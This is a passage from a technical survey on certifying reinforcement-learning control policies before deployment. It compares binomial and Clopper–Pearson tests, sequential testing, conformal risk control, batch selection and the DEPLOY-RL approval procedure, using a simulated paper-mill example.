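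Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove both the bound and the resulting limit on false approvals for robot policies. They also checked the limit on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose torso had to stay within a set range of heights in at least 70% of runs, with δ = 0.2. They generated 20 random action sequences and tested each one 1,000 times. Each test had ten runs, and a sequence passed if it failed at most one of them. Sequences that violated the requirement passed less than 20% of the time, which closely matched the binomial calculation. The work the method requires depends only on ε, δ and the number of runs, so it is the same for a complicated robot as for a simple one.

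### Testing policies from outside vendors

A direct test doesn't require access to the policy's network or training data, so it suits controllers that developers want to keep secret. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a buyer who can only send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions back. One of its motivating cases is mobile-phone networks, where operators combine equipment from several vendors.

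An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget, so a policy can't look safe by ending episodes early. A policy passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, is at most 5%. The experiments covered twelve policies, trained with four algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, and ran 10,000 episodes for each policy in each test condition. Without added noise, only two policies passed, both trained with an algorithm that penalises safety violations during training.

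Combining the two kinds of failure changed some verdicts. One policy for the Ant robot failed its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A policy for a simulated car failed its task in 1.6% of episodes and exceeded the budget in 3.0%, and would have passed on either rate alone. The combined rate was 4.6%, with an upper bound of 5.1%, so the policy failed the test.

The car policy was rejected partly because of a correction for multiple tests. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold at once, so they divided the 10% error probability by nine. Without this division, the car policy's bound would be about 4.9%, and it would pass. The division is appropriate for a claim about which noise levels a policy can handle. But if a contract specifies one mix of noise levels, only the failure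 rate under that mix matters, so a single test at the full δ is enough.

One of the two successful policies, which steered a simulated robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise. Adding noise to its actions, at 10% of their range, left the rate at 3.0%. Adding noise to its observations, at 5% of their range, raised it to 39%. The results also depended strongly on the safety budget. GS and colleagues trained the penalised policies with a cost limit of 25 but used a budget of 100 in the main tests. For the other successful policy, under small adversarial disturbances, the upper bound averaged over the nine settings was 3% with a budget of 100 and 80% with a budget of 25.

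The experiments also show that pass/fail scores can give tighter bounds than rewards. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a guaranteed lower limit on average reward. For the goal-seeking policy, 10,000 episodes gave an average reward of 21.7 but a lower limit of −278, because the inequality depends on the full range of possible rewards. For the same episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate was within half a percentage point of the observed rate.

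### The dispute over conformal prediction

Some control researchers have presented tests of this kind as applications of conformal prediction. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that this is a mistake. They consider *training-conditional* conformal prediction, the stronger version whose bound holds with high probability for the calibration set in hand. They argue that when each run is scored only as pass or fail, this method gives no confidence bound on the failure rate, and that testers should use methods such as Clopper–Pearson.

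Their example has two calibration runs of the policy, each scored 0 for success or 1 for failure. The conformal method predicts a set of scores that the next run might have. It gives each possible score a p-value, which is the number of calibration scores at least as high, plus one, divided by three. It then keeps the scores whose p-value is above a chosen significance level, here 0.8. Success always has a p-value of 1, so it is always in the set. Failure is in the set only if both runs failed:

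| Failures in two runs | p-value of "failure" | Predicted set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | success only |
| 1 | 2/3 | success only |
| 2 | 1 | success or failure |

Suppose we want the set to contain the next score at least 80% of the time. A theorem Vladimir Vovk published in 2012 guarantees that at least 0.2² = 4% of calibration sets lead to a prediction this good. The figure is so low because there are only two runs. If the true failure rate is 30%, the prediction "success only" is right 70% of the time, which is below the 80% target. The prediction "success or failure" is always right, and it comes up when both runs fail, which has probability 0.3² = 9%. This is more than 4%, so the guarantee is met, but only because of a prediction that rules out neither outcome.

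If one run succeeds and the other fails, the method predicts "success only". The true failure rate is 30%, so an interval fixed at 0–20% will not contain it however many times someone repeats the experiment. The prediction therefore doesn't justify concluding with 4% confidence that the failure rate is at most 20%. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem describes how often the predicted sets are good enough and doesn't estimate the failure rate.

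They are right about what the theorem says, but an approval procedure doesn't have to treat all predicted sets alike. Suppose the tester approves the policy only if the set excludes failure. A policy with a failure rate p above 20% then passes with probability 1 − p², which is less than 1 − 0.2² = 96%. This is too weak to be a useful safety test, but 96% is a valid limit on the chance of a false approval. With 500 runs, the tester can choose a significance level at which the set excludes failure if at most 16 runs fail. The same argument then gives a 3.4% chance of approving a policy that fails 5% of the time, exactly as in the binomial test. Uninformative sets don't cause false approvals, because the tester withholds approval whenever one comes up.

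So the critique rules out a careless reading of the theorem, but it doesn't seem to invalidate this kind of approval rule. It also has little effect on the results of Vincent and colleagues, which Coppola and Mazo list among the incorrect applications. Vincent and colleagues prove their failure bound directly from the binomial distribution. The disputed claim is their remark after the proof that applying conformal prediction to pass/fail data "reduces to the Clopper-Pearson result". None of their guarantees depends on this remark, and it is correct in the sense that the two approaches give the same cut-offs.

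Coppola and Mazo also object to Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which deals with regions of starting states that a neural network has marked as safe. They argue that the theorem's levels must be fixed in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal let them depend on the calibration data. How serious this is depends on which value changes with the data. A tester who fixes n and δ and then calculates an upper bound from the failure count is using Clopper–Pearson, whose proof allows the bound to depend on the count. It is a different claim to report an error probability of 0.05% after seeing 10 failures in 500 runs, on the grounds that a policy at the 5% limit would rarely do so well. If the rule was to approve with up to 16 failures, its error probability is still 3.4%.

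Neither group appears to have published a reply or correction. Lin and Bansal posted the latest version of their paper in April 2024, before the critique. Coppola and Mazo leave open whether some other form of conformal prediction could estimate failure rates. On either view, conformal prediction adds nothing to the binomial test for one policy with pass/fail episodes, and the binomial test is easier to explain. Conformal methods are more useful when the calibration cases are many different policies.

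### Choosing among several candidates

The guarantee so far covers one test of one policy. At δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes is about 40% for ten independent tests and 64% for 20.

The same problem arises if the team tests every candidate and submits the one with the lowest failure bound. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 copies of the same policy. Each copy gets its own test runs, so the bounds differ by chance, and the lowest is likely to be too low. If each of m bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the lowest is only guaranteed to hold with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. This worst case occurs when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is so much better that it always has the lowest bound, its bound still holds with probability 1 − δ, but the team can't know in advance that this is the case.

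They also measured the effect on a simulated robot hand turning an egg whose weight and friction were uncertain. They ran each of 20 plans 30 times, picked the plan with the lowest bound on its 70th-percentile cost, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times. The bound on the chosen plan was supposed to hold at least 80% of the time, but it did so only when they applied a correction.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates, m, and works even if all candidates face the same scenarios. For independent tests, the Šidák correction allows slightly more per test, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, both come to about 0.0025. A zero-failure test at ε = 0.05 then takes 117 episodes per candidate instead of 59. The number of episodes only doubles, but a policy with a 1% failure rate now passes 31% of the time instead of 55%.

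A fresh test after selection is often better than splitting δ across the candidates. The team compares the candidates in any way it likes, picks one, freezes it, and tests it on new episodes at the full δ. The new episodes had no influence on the choice, so the ordinary guarantee applies. Twenty split tests of 117 episodes each use 2,340 episodes. The team could instead run 50 episodes on each candidate and keep 1,340 for the final test. If every candidate fails 3% of the time, the split tests have a 44% chance of approving at least one, while the final test has about a 98% chance of approving the chosen one. Splitting δ makes more sense if the operator wants to approve several policies at once.

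*Learn then Test*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three co-authors published in 2021, tests each candidate setting against the null hypothesis that its risk is too high. It calculates a p-value for each setting from the test data and approves those for which it can reject the hypothesis, with a correction that keeps the chance of even one wrong approval below δ. Unlike conformal risk control, it doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as the setting becomes more cautious.

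One of its corrections avoids splitting δ. Suppose a controller has 20 possible speed limits. Before looking at the test data, the team orders them from the one it most expects to pass to the one it least expects to pass. It tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first that fails. A wrong approval can occur only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The team can use the same 500 scenarios for every setting. But if the first setting fails, the team can't approve any, even if the second would have passed.

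Repeated attempts by one team need the same care. The two attempts in the mill's contract use up its whole α of 0.10. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the operator can halve δ each time, to 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding 0.10. The zero-failure test then grows from 59 episodes on the first attempt to 86 on the third and 181 on the tenth. Each attempt needs new episodes, because if a team retrains its policy on the scenarios it failed and then repeats the test on them, a pass shows only that the policy can learn those scenarios.

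### Stopping a test early

Stopping a 500-episode test when the result is clear after 150 saves episodes, but checking the results repeatedly gives an unsafe policy more chances to pass. GS and colleagues list the fewest episodes needed for approval with each number of failures, at 90% confidence and a failure-rate limit of 5%: 45 episodes for no failures, 77 for one, 105 for two and 132 for three. They suggest adding episodes only as long as approval still looks feasible. Each test length is correct if the tester chose it in advance. But if the tester checks at all four points and approves the policy the first time it passes, a policy with a true failure rate of 5% is approved about 20% of the time, not 10%, and more checks raise this further.

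*Sequential tests* let a tester check the results after every episode without losing the guarantee. The tester keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1. Suppose ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05, and the developers hope for a failure rate of 1%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 1% failure rate divided by its probability at a 5% failure rate. The tester approves the policy when the score reaches 1/δ = 20.

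For an unsafe policy, each episode multiplies the score by at most 1 on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1/20, however long the test continues. A policy with no failures needs 73 episodes to pass instead of 59, and each failure adds about 40 more. But a policy with a 1% failure rate almost always passes within 500 episodes, after 122 on average, whereas the fixed 59-episode test rejects it 45% of the time. The hoped-for rate has to be realistic, because a policy that fails 3% of the time reaches 20 only about half the time in this test, no matter how long it runs.

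*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to compare two robot policies. Its method, N-SCORE, multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials, where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results, each between 0 and 1. The number ξ sets how strongly each trial counts, and the method adjusts it using only earlier results.

They applied several sequential tests to data from a study that compared two ways of training robots for household and similar tasks. In simulation, the fixed plan of 200 trials per policy on each of five tasks required 2,000 trials, while the sequential tests needed between 1,280 and 1,510 with pass/fail results. On real robots, the tests needed between 376 and 426 of 500 trials. STEP, an earlier test designed specifically for pass/fail results, needed the fewest trials in both cases. The savings came from the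 easier comparisons. On three of the five real-robot tasks, none of the tests reached a decision within the 50 trials available per policy.

As printed, the main theorem of Snyder and colleagues bounds the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. Their proof, which uses Ville's inequality, instead bounds the probability that the test declares the new policy better when it isn't. The first probability corresponds to the false-go rate among approvals, and the second to the false-go rate among unsafe policies.

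The largest savings, about 70% in simulation and 43–48% on real robots, came from giving partial credit for completed steps of a task. These savings don't carry over to a contract that limits the failure rate, because partial credit measures average progress. A policy could improve its score by getting further in the episodes it fails, without failing less often.

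## Calibrating an approval rule with conformal risk control

A direct test judges each policy only on its own episodes. A team that has already trained and labelled hundreds of similar policies can instead use them as a calibration set. A certifier scores each new policy after a short test, and the scores of earlier unsafe policies determine how low the new score must be for approval.

Calibration takes a lot of data. Suppose the short test takes 100 episodes and a reliable label takes another 500. A calibration set of 500 policies then requires 300,000 episodes, not counting those used to train the certifier. Each later approval saves 400 episodes over a 500-episode direct test, so the method has to approve 750 policies before it saves as many episodes as the calibration set used. It therefore suits organisations that screen policies in large numbers or already have a labelled archive. A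 plant that expects three submissions a year is better off testing each one directly.

### The theorem and its proof

Conformal risk control has a setting λ, and higher values of λ make the procedure more cautious. Each case i has a loss Lᵢ(λ), which depends on the setting. The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues has four main conditions:

- The n calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable.
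- No loss is ever larger than some fixed number B.
- No loss rises as λ increases.
- At the most cautious setting, every loss is at most α.

The procedure uses the smallest λ that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

or the most cautious setting if no λ does. The theorem states that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof compares this λ with one that nobody could calculate in practice:

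1. Imagine that someone already knew the next case's loss at every setting. They could choose the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. Call this λ′.
2. The real procedure doesn't know the next loss, so it puts the worst possible value, B, in its place. Any setting that passes with B would also pass with the true loss, so the real λ is at least as cautious as λ′.
3. Losses never rise with caution, so the next case's loss at the real λ is no larger than its loss at λ′.
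4. λ′ depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. Since the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at λ′ is the average of all n + 1. That average is at most α by the choice of λ′.

Only the third step requires losses that never rise with caution, and it is the step that fails for the false-go rate among approvals.

### The approval threshold

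For approvals, the setting is a threshold on the certifier's risk score. The operator approves a policy if its score is strictly below the threshold, so a lower threshold is more cautious. The loss is 1 if the rule approves an unsafe policy and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only remove approvals, so the loss never rises, and at the lowest threshold the rule approves nothing and the loss is 0. With B = 1, the operator chooses the loosest threshold for which

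(false gos in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 calibration policies, this allows 49 false gos at α = 0.10, 24 at α = 0.05 and 4 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001 the rule can't approve anything, because the "+ 1" alone contributes 1/501, or about 0.2%. That level needs at least 999 calibration policies, and with 999, none may be a false go.

At α = 0.10, the rule amounts to finding the 50th lowest score among the unsafe calibration policies and approving any new policy that scores lower. This gives a shorter proof for the approval case. A new policy is a false go only if it is one of the 50 lowest-scoring unsafe policies among all 501. There are at most 50 such policies, and the new one is equally likely to be any of the 501, so the probability of a false go is at most 50/501, or 9.98%.

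As an example, suppose that 150 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe and that the certifier produces the following results:

| Threshold | Unsafe approved (of 150) | Safe approved (of 350) | (False gos + 1)/501 | Unsafe share of approvals | Share of unsafe approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 120 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 220 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.08 | 24 | 265 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 16.0% |
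| 0.10 | 32 | 288 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| 0.15 | 49 | 315 | 10.0% | 13.5% | 32.7% |

If the 50th lowest unsafe score is 0.15, the rule for α = 0.10 uses the last row. It approves 73% of policies, including nearly a third of the unsafe ones. The theorem allows this because it limits only the joint false-go rate. If the calibration set had contained only 49 unsafe policies, the rule would have approved every submission.

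Jang and colleagues aim for the same joint bound with a different rule, which adds a calibrated margin to the certifier's predicted risk. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, derive the threshold rule above through hypothesis testing and show that it is equivalent to conformal risk control. They also point out that a bound on the joint rate limits the expected number of false gos over a series of decisions. If 40 exchangeable policies arrive and α = 0.10, the expected number is at most 4, even if the operator uses the same calibration set throughout. This expectation is again an average over calibration sets.

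Conformal risk control also allows for mistakes of different severity. Suppose an unsafe policy that only spoils paper has a loss of 0.2, and one that damages the machine has a loss of 1. At α = 0.10, the operator can then loosen the threshold as long as the total calibration loss stays at or below 49.1. For example, approving 45 policies that spoil paper and 40 that damage the machine gives a total of 49.

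A better certifier lets the rule approve more policies. Bai and Jin prove that with unlimited calibration data, the best score ranks cases by expected loss divided by expected benefit. If all safe policies are equally valuable, this score ranks policies by their probability of being unsafe. The rule should tolerate twice the risk for a policy that would save twice as much energy as another.

The operator has to fix α before seeing the calibration results, much as *Conformal Policy Control* has practitioners set the acceptable risk before deployment.

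The labels also matter, because the theorem limits approvals of policies *labelled* unsafe. If the label is "safe" whenever at most 5% of 500 episodes fail, a policy with a true failure rate of 6% gets a "safe" label about 20% of the time. A stricter rule labels a calibration policy safe only when it passes the direct test, with at most 16 failures in 500. A truly unsafe policy then gets a "safe" label at most 3.4% of the time. If 30% of policies are truly unsafe, the probability that a policy is both truly unsafe and approved is then at most α plus about 1 percentage point. However, the stricter rule also labels more borderline safe policies unsafe, which lowers the threshold.

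### A bound for the calibration set in hand

The theorem limits only the average rate across calibration sets, so the true rate for a single set can differ from that average, as in split conformal prediction. For 500 policies and α = 0.10, the true joint rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 50 and 451, provided there are enough unsafe policies to set a threshold. Its mean is 9.98% and its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the tail of this distribution gives the share of calibration sets whose true rate exceeds a given level. About 48% of calibration sets give a true rate above 10%, and 5% give a rate above 12.3%.

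An operator who wants more certainty can use the method in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). The paper developed it for models that output a set of possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses. The method gives the stronger kind of bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the calibration set in hand. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, then picks the least cautious setting such that this upper bound is below α there and at every more cautious setting.

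The operator can search through hundreds of thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, provided the risk rises steadily as the threshold loosens. At the critical threshold, the true joint rate is exactly α. The method can choose a looser threshold only if the confidence bound at the critical one is also below α, and so below the true rate. This single event has probability at most δ, however many thresholds the operator examines.

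Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound for losses of 0 or 1, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound from the direct test with calibration policies in place of episodes. For 500 policies and δ = 0.05, the two methods compare as follows:

| α | False gos allowed, average guarantee | True rate exceeded by one set in twenty | False gos allowed, 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | 12.3% | 38 |
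| 0.05 | 24 | 6.7% | 16 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1.8% | 1 |

With an unlucky calibration set, the false-go rate can exceed the target by a larger proportion when α is small. At α = 0.10, one set in twenty gives a rate more than about a quarter above the target, but at α = 0.01 one in twenty gives a rate more than about 80% above it. Using Hoeffding's inequality as the confidence bound would allow only 22 false gos at α = 0.10 instead of 38. For α = 0.001, the 95% guarantee needs at least 2,995 calibration policies, while the average guarantee needs at least 999.

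The stricter rule seems the better default for a single plant, since at α = 0.10 it only lowers the number of permitted false gos from 49 to 38. It requires policies drawn independently from one source, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

### Limiting the rate among unsafe policies

An operator can limit the share of unsafe policies that the rule approves by calibrating on unsafe policies alone. The same formula applies, with n as the number of unsafe policies. With 150 unsafe policies and a limit of 10%, the rule can approve up to 14 of them, since (14 + 1)/151 is 9.9%. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.15 to 0.05, and the rule approves 47% of all policies instead of 73%.

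The joint bound doesn't provide this protection. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example in which half of all candidates are bad and the joint error rate is limited to 5%, but the rule accepts more than 9% of the bad candidates.

Calibrating on unsafe policies also keeps the guarantee valid when the share of unsafe submissions changes. If that share rises from 30% to 60%, the rule still approves at most 10% of the unsafe policies on average. Unlike a direct test, however, this approach requires new unsafe policies to resemble those in the calibration set. If the calibration set contains policies that fail because of sensor noise, and a new training method produces policies that fail because of delays, the certifier may give the new ones low risk scores.

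The smaller calibration set also makes the result less certain. With 150 unsafe policies, one calibration set in twenty leads to a true rate above about 14%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe policies, or roughly 330 policies in total if 30% are unsafe.

### Limiting the rate among approvals

The false-go rate among approvals is harder to limit because its denominator also changes with the threshold. It can be turned into an average loss, as Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, does for image classifiers that may decline to answer. For approvals, the loss is

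- 1 for an unsafe policy that the rule approves,
- 0 for a safe policy that the rule approves,
- α for any policy that the rule doesn't approve.

The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the false-go rate among approvals is at most α. But when lowering the threshold removes a policy's approval, the policy's loss falls from 1 to α if it is unsafe and rises from 0 to α if it is safe. The third step of the proof therefore fails.

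Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in their original article that such losses can break the guarantee completely. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) work out how the original article's counterexample depends on the number of settings. Suppose there are 1,000 bad settings, each with a true risk of 20% and independent losses, plus one safe setting. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.10, a bad setting passes if it has at most nine losses, which has a probability of 0.23%. At least one bad setting then passes about 90% of the time, and the expected loss is 18%, above the 10% bound. With 100 bad settings, the expected loss is only 4%, so the bound holds.

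Angelopoulos and colleagues also offered a fix, which replaces each loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the rule then never approves anything. Every policy's loss is α once the rule stops approving it, so the new loss is never below α, and adding the "+ 1" pushes the calibration average above α at every threshold.

#### A correction for unstable thresholds

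Real approval thresholds are less erratic than those in the counterexample, because neighbouring thresholds approve almost the same policies. Angelopoulos (2026) uses this by comparing the threshold calculated from n cases with the one calculated from all n + 1. If adding or removing a case hardly changes the loss, the expected loss can't be far above α.

For a rule that picks the loosest threshold with an observed rate of at most α, the excess in the expected loss is at most

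β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is removed, and E[K] is its average. With n = 500 and α = 0.10, each place adds about 0.36 percentage points to β, so if E[K] is 3, β is about 1.1 points.

β is a limit on the average loss over all cases, including those the rule declines, so the error rate among approvals can exceed the target by up to β divided by the share approved. The article's corollary, as printed, omits this division and adds β directly to the error rate among answered cases. In the example, the loosest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 10% is 0.10, which approves 64% of policies. The guaranteed rate is then 10% + 1.1%/0.64, or 11.7%. If the rule approved only a tenth of policies, the same β would allow a rate of nearly 21%. To guarantee 10% in the example, the operator would need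 to aim for about 8%.

The size of K depends on the certifier. If the certifier ranks policies well, the share of unsafe policies among those approved rises clearly past α as the threshold loosens, and adding or removing one case barely changes where the share crosses α. If the share stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking, one case can move the threshold a long way.

Nobody knows E[K] exactly. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the correction by repeatedly resampling the calibration data, but doesn't prove that the estimate is reliable for a finite sample. In an experiment with 1,000 images and a target accuracy of 90% on answered cases, the estimated β was 0.6 percentage points. Without correction, accuracy was only slightly below 90%.

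#### A short list of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid having to estimate stability. They restrict the choice to m thresholds fixed in advance and assume independent cases. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 20 thresholds and 500 policies, D is 6.9 percentage points. Dividing by an approval share of 64% gives 10.8 points, which is more than the 10% target. With 10,000 policies, D falls to 1.5 points. If the operator then aims for 7%, the rule approves about 52% of policies, so the excess among approvals is about 3 points and the guaranteed rate is about 10%. Adding thresholds raises D only slightly, because D depends on the logarithm of m, but the calibration set has to be large to keep D small. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that no one can improve the general rate, √(ln m / n), for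 this rule without further assumptions.

The worst case may be rare in practice. In their test on detecting objects in photographs, where the loss was also non-monotone, the uncorrected rule's average loss was close to its target. This and the image-classification result suggest that the uncorrected rule often does little harm, but they don't guarantee this for a new certifier.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives a bound for the calibration set in hand. With a chosen probability, the error rate among accepted cases is below its limit and the share accepted is above a minimum. The minimum is needed because the error rate is hard to estimate when few cases are accepted. Reducing the minimum to a quarter of its value doubles the method's safety margin but quadruples that of a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality.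 On one collection of images, Yu and Liu's method could certify acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than the simpler method, but on another the simpler method did better.

With only 500 policies, *Learn then Test* offers a simpler route. At a threshold fixed in advance, each approved calibration policy is unsafe with a probability equal to the true false-go rate among approvals. The ordinary binomial test therefore applies, with approved policies in place of episodes. Suppose the operator wrote down the five thresholds in the example beforehand and tests them from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first that fails. For a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05, the results are:

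| Threshold | False gos among approvals | Probability of so few if the true rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 of 124 | 0.4% | pass |
| 0.05 | 14 of 234 | 2.1% | pass |
| 0.08 | 24 of 289 | 20% | fail |

With the threshold of 0.05, the operator approves 47% of policies, well below the uncorrected rule's 64%, but the 95% guarantee applies to the calibration set in hand and doesn't rely on an estimate of stability. The first threshold on the list shouldn't be too strict, because a threshold with fewer than 29 approvals fails even with no false gos.

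### Approving policies in batches

If many policies arrive together, an operator can limit the expected share of false gos among those approved without any correction term. Jin and Candès developed the method for tasks such as choosing drug candidates for laboratory tests. Applied to policies, it starts with a *conformal p-value* for each submission:

p = (unsafe calibration policies with a lower score + 1) / (n + 1).

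A low p-value means that few unsafe policies looked as good as this one. The probability that a policy is unsafe *and* has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. With m submissions, approving every policy with a p-value of at most t therefore produces at most m × t false gos on average. If k policies qualify, the estimated share of false gos is m × t / k. To keep this estimate at or below the target q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for multiple tests, picks the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most q × k / m.

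Suppose the operator receives 20 policies, q is 10%, and there are 500 calibration policies. The cut-off for approving k policies is then 0.5% × k. If 27 unsafe calibration policies score lower than the twelfth-best submission, its p-value is 28/501, or 5.6%, which is below its cut-off of 6%. If the thirteenth-best has a p-value of 8.2%, above its cut-off of 6.5%, and the remaining seven also have p-values above their cut-offs, the operator approves the best twelve.

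The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so they aren't independent. Jin and Candès prove that the expected share of false selections is still at most q if the calibration cases and submissions are independent draws from one source. They also prove a version for exchangeable cases. Bai and Jin extend the approach to losses of different sizes.

The choice of guarantee can matter a lot. Jin and Candès tested this on a set of candidate HIV drugs in which only 3% of the molecules were active. They first selected every molecule that a conformal prediction method marked as active at the 90% level. The method's overall error rate was almost exactly 10%, as guaranteed, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Even at the 99% level, more than 35% of those selected were inactive. Their own method kept the share of inactive molecules among those selected close to the chosen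 target.

The guarantee is weaker for small batches. A batch with no approvals counts as having no false gos, which lowers the expected share. With only one submission, the procedure approves it if p is at most q. This is the same as the threshold rule for the joint rate, so a plant that receives policies one at a time gains nothing from this method. In the example, the threshold is then 0.15, and 13.5% of approvals are false gos although q is 10%.

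The guarantee also doesn't cover a later choice within the batch. If the operator approves twelve policies and installs the one with the largest predicted energy saving, policies chosen this way could be unsafe more than 10% of the time, because aggressive policies may save more energy and fail more often. The operator can use the batch procedure to draw up a shortlist, then run a direct test of the policy it intends to install, using new episodes.

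## DEPLOY-RL: a published approval procedure, step by step

DEPLOY-RL, which Jang and colleagues published at the AI conference IJCAI in 2026, starts with a short test that searches for the conditions in which a candidate begins to fail. A certifier then predicts the candidate's risk from the results. DEPLOY-RL uses this prediction and a margin calculated from a calibration set of 500 policies to choose between go, no-go and abstain.

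### Searching for the failure boundary

In the simulated paper mill, a stress scenario is a combination of sensor noise, delay and drift. A policy fails a scenario if its episode score is below the contract's threshold of 0.8. A regular grid of scenarios puts most episodes far from the boundary between success and failure, where the outcome is easy to predict.

DEPLOY-RL instead starts with 50 scenarios and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested points along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tests the scenario x with the highest value of

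a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + β σ(x) + γ w(x),

refits the model and repeats. Here μ(x) is the predicted score and σ(x) its uncertainty. The weight w(x) is the scenario's probability density under the contract, divided by its density if all scenarios were equally likely. Jang and colleagues set β to 2 and let γ rise from 0.5 towards 2 during the search.

Suppose scenario A has a predicted score of 0.80 with uncertainty 0.05, and scenario B has 0.95 with uncertainty 0.30. The first two terms give A a value of 0.10 and B a value of 0.45, so the search would test B, whose outcome is much less certain. If A is common under the contract (w = 3) and B is rare (w = 0.3), the third term at γ = 0.5 raises A's value to 1.60 and B's to 0.60, so the search tests A instead.

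Without the third term, the formula is the *straddle* rule, which dates from 2005. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the weight given to uncertainty affects the search. With a weight of 1, the search tested only points with a predicted value near the threshold, and with a weight of 10 it spread its points almost evenly. Their algorithm draws the weight at random at each step, and they prove that the expected classification error then shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't cover DEPLOY-RL, which uses a fixed weight and adds the third term.

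The extra term can also dominate the search. After normalisation, the first term varies by at most 1 and the second by at most 2, but the extra term can reach 2.5 at the start and almost 10 later. Suppose normal conditions fill a tenth of the stress space and carry 70% of the contract's probability, with the other 30% spread evenly over the whole space. After about five steps, the search would select only normal scenarios, however uncertain the stressful ones remained. The term has no effect if all scenarios are equally likely.

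Jang and colleagues give a formula for how fast the search reduces the contract probability of scenarios whose predicted score is close to 0.8. They call it "semi-empirical" because one of its constants comes from their experiments. As printed, the formula can't hold at every step, because it would eventually make that probability negative. The approval guarantee doesn't depend on the formula, so a poor search makes the certifier less accurate, but the bound still holds.

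### From search results to a verdict

The certifier is a neural network that Jang and colleagues trained on 200 separate policies. It takes a summary of the search, including boundary coverage, tail risk and recovery times, and outputs a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1.

Each calibration policy goes through the same search and then runs in M fresh scenarios drawn from the contract distribution. Its label y is 1 (unsafe) if more than 5% of these fresh episodes fail, and 0 (safe) otherwise. The next step compares label and prediction:

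s = max(0, y − p̂).

A safe policy always gets s = 0, even if the certifier predicted a high risk. An unsafe policy gets 1 − p̂, so a prediction of 0.98 gives 0.02 and a prediction of 0.30 gives 0.70. The score therefore penalises only underestimates of risk. With 500 calibration policies and α = 0.10, the margin q is the 451st smallest score. The verdict on a new policy is

- go if p̂ + q ≤ ε,
- no-go if p̂ > ε,
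- abstain otherwise.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and q = 0.03, the rule approves policies with a predicted risk of up to 0.02, abstains between 0.02 and 0.05, and rejects anything higher.

The labels need fresh scenarios because the search deliberately over-represents the boundary. A policy that fails only in scenarios with a total contract probability of 2% is safe, but if 30 of its 152 searched scenarios fall in that region, it fails about 20% of the search and would be labelled "unsafe". Kim's robot-arm trials showed how large such distortions can be. Reweighting the results would not help, because the search always picks the point with the highest value and so has no sampling probabilities to correct for.

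Jang and colleagues explain the rule against reuse in terms of exchangeability. But policies would still be exchangeable if every policy went through the same search and got its label from that search. The bound would then be valid for the wrong property, because it would limit approvals of policies that often fail in *searched* scenarios.

### The assumptions and the proof

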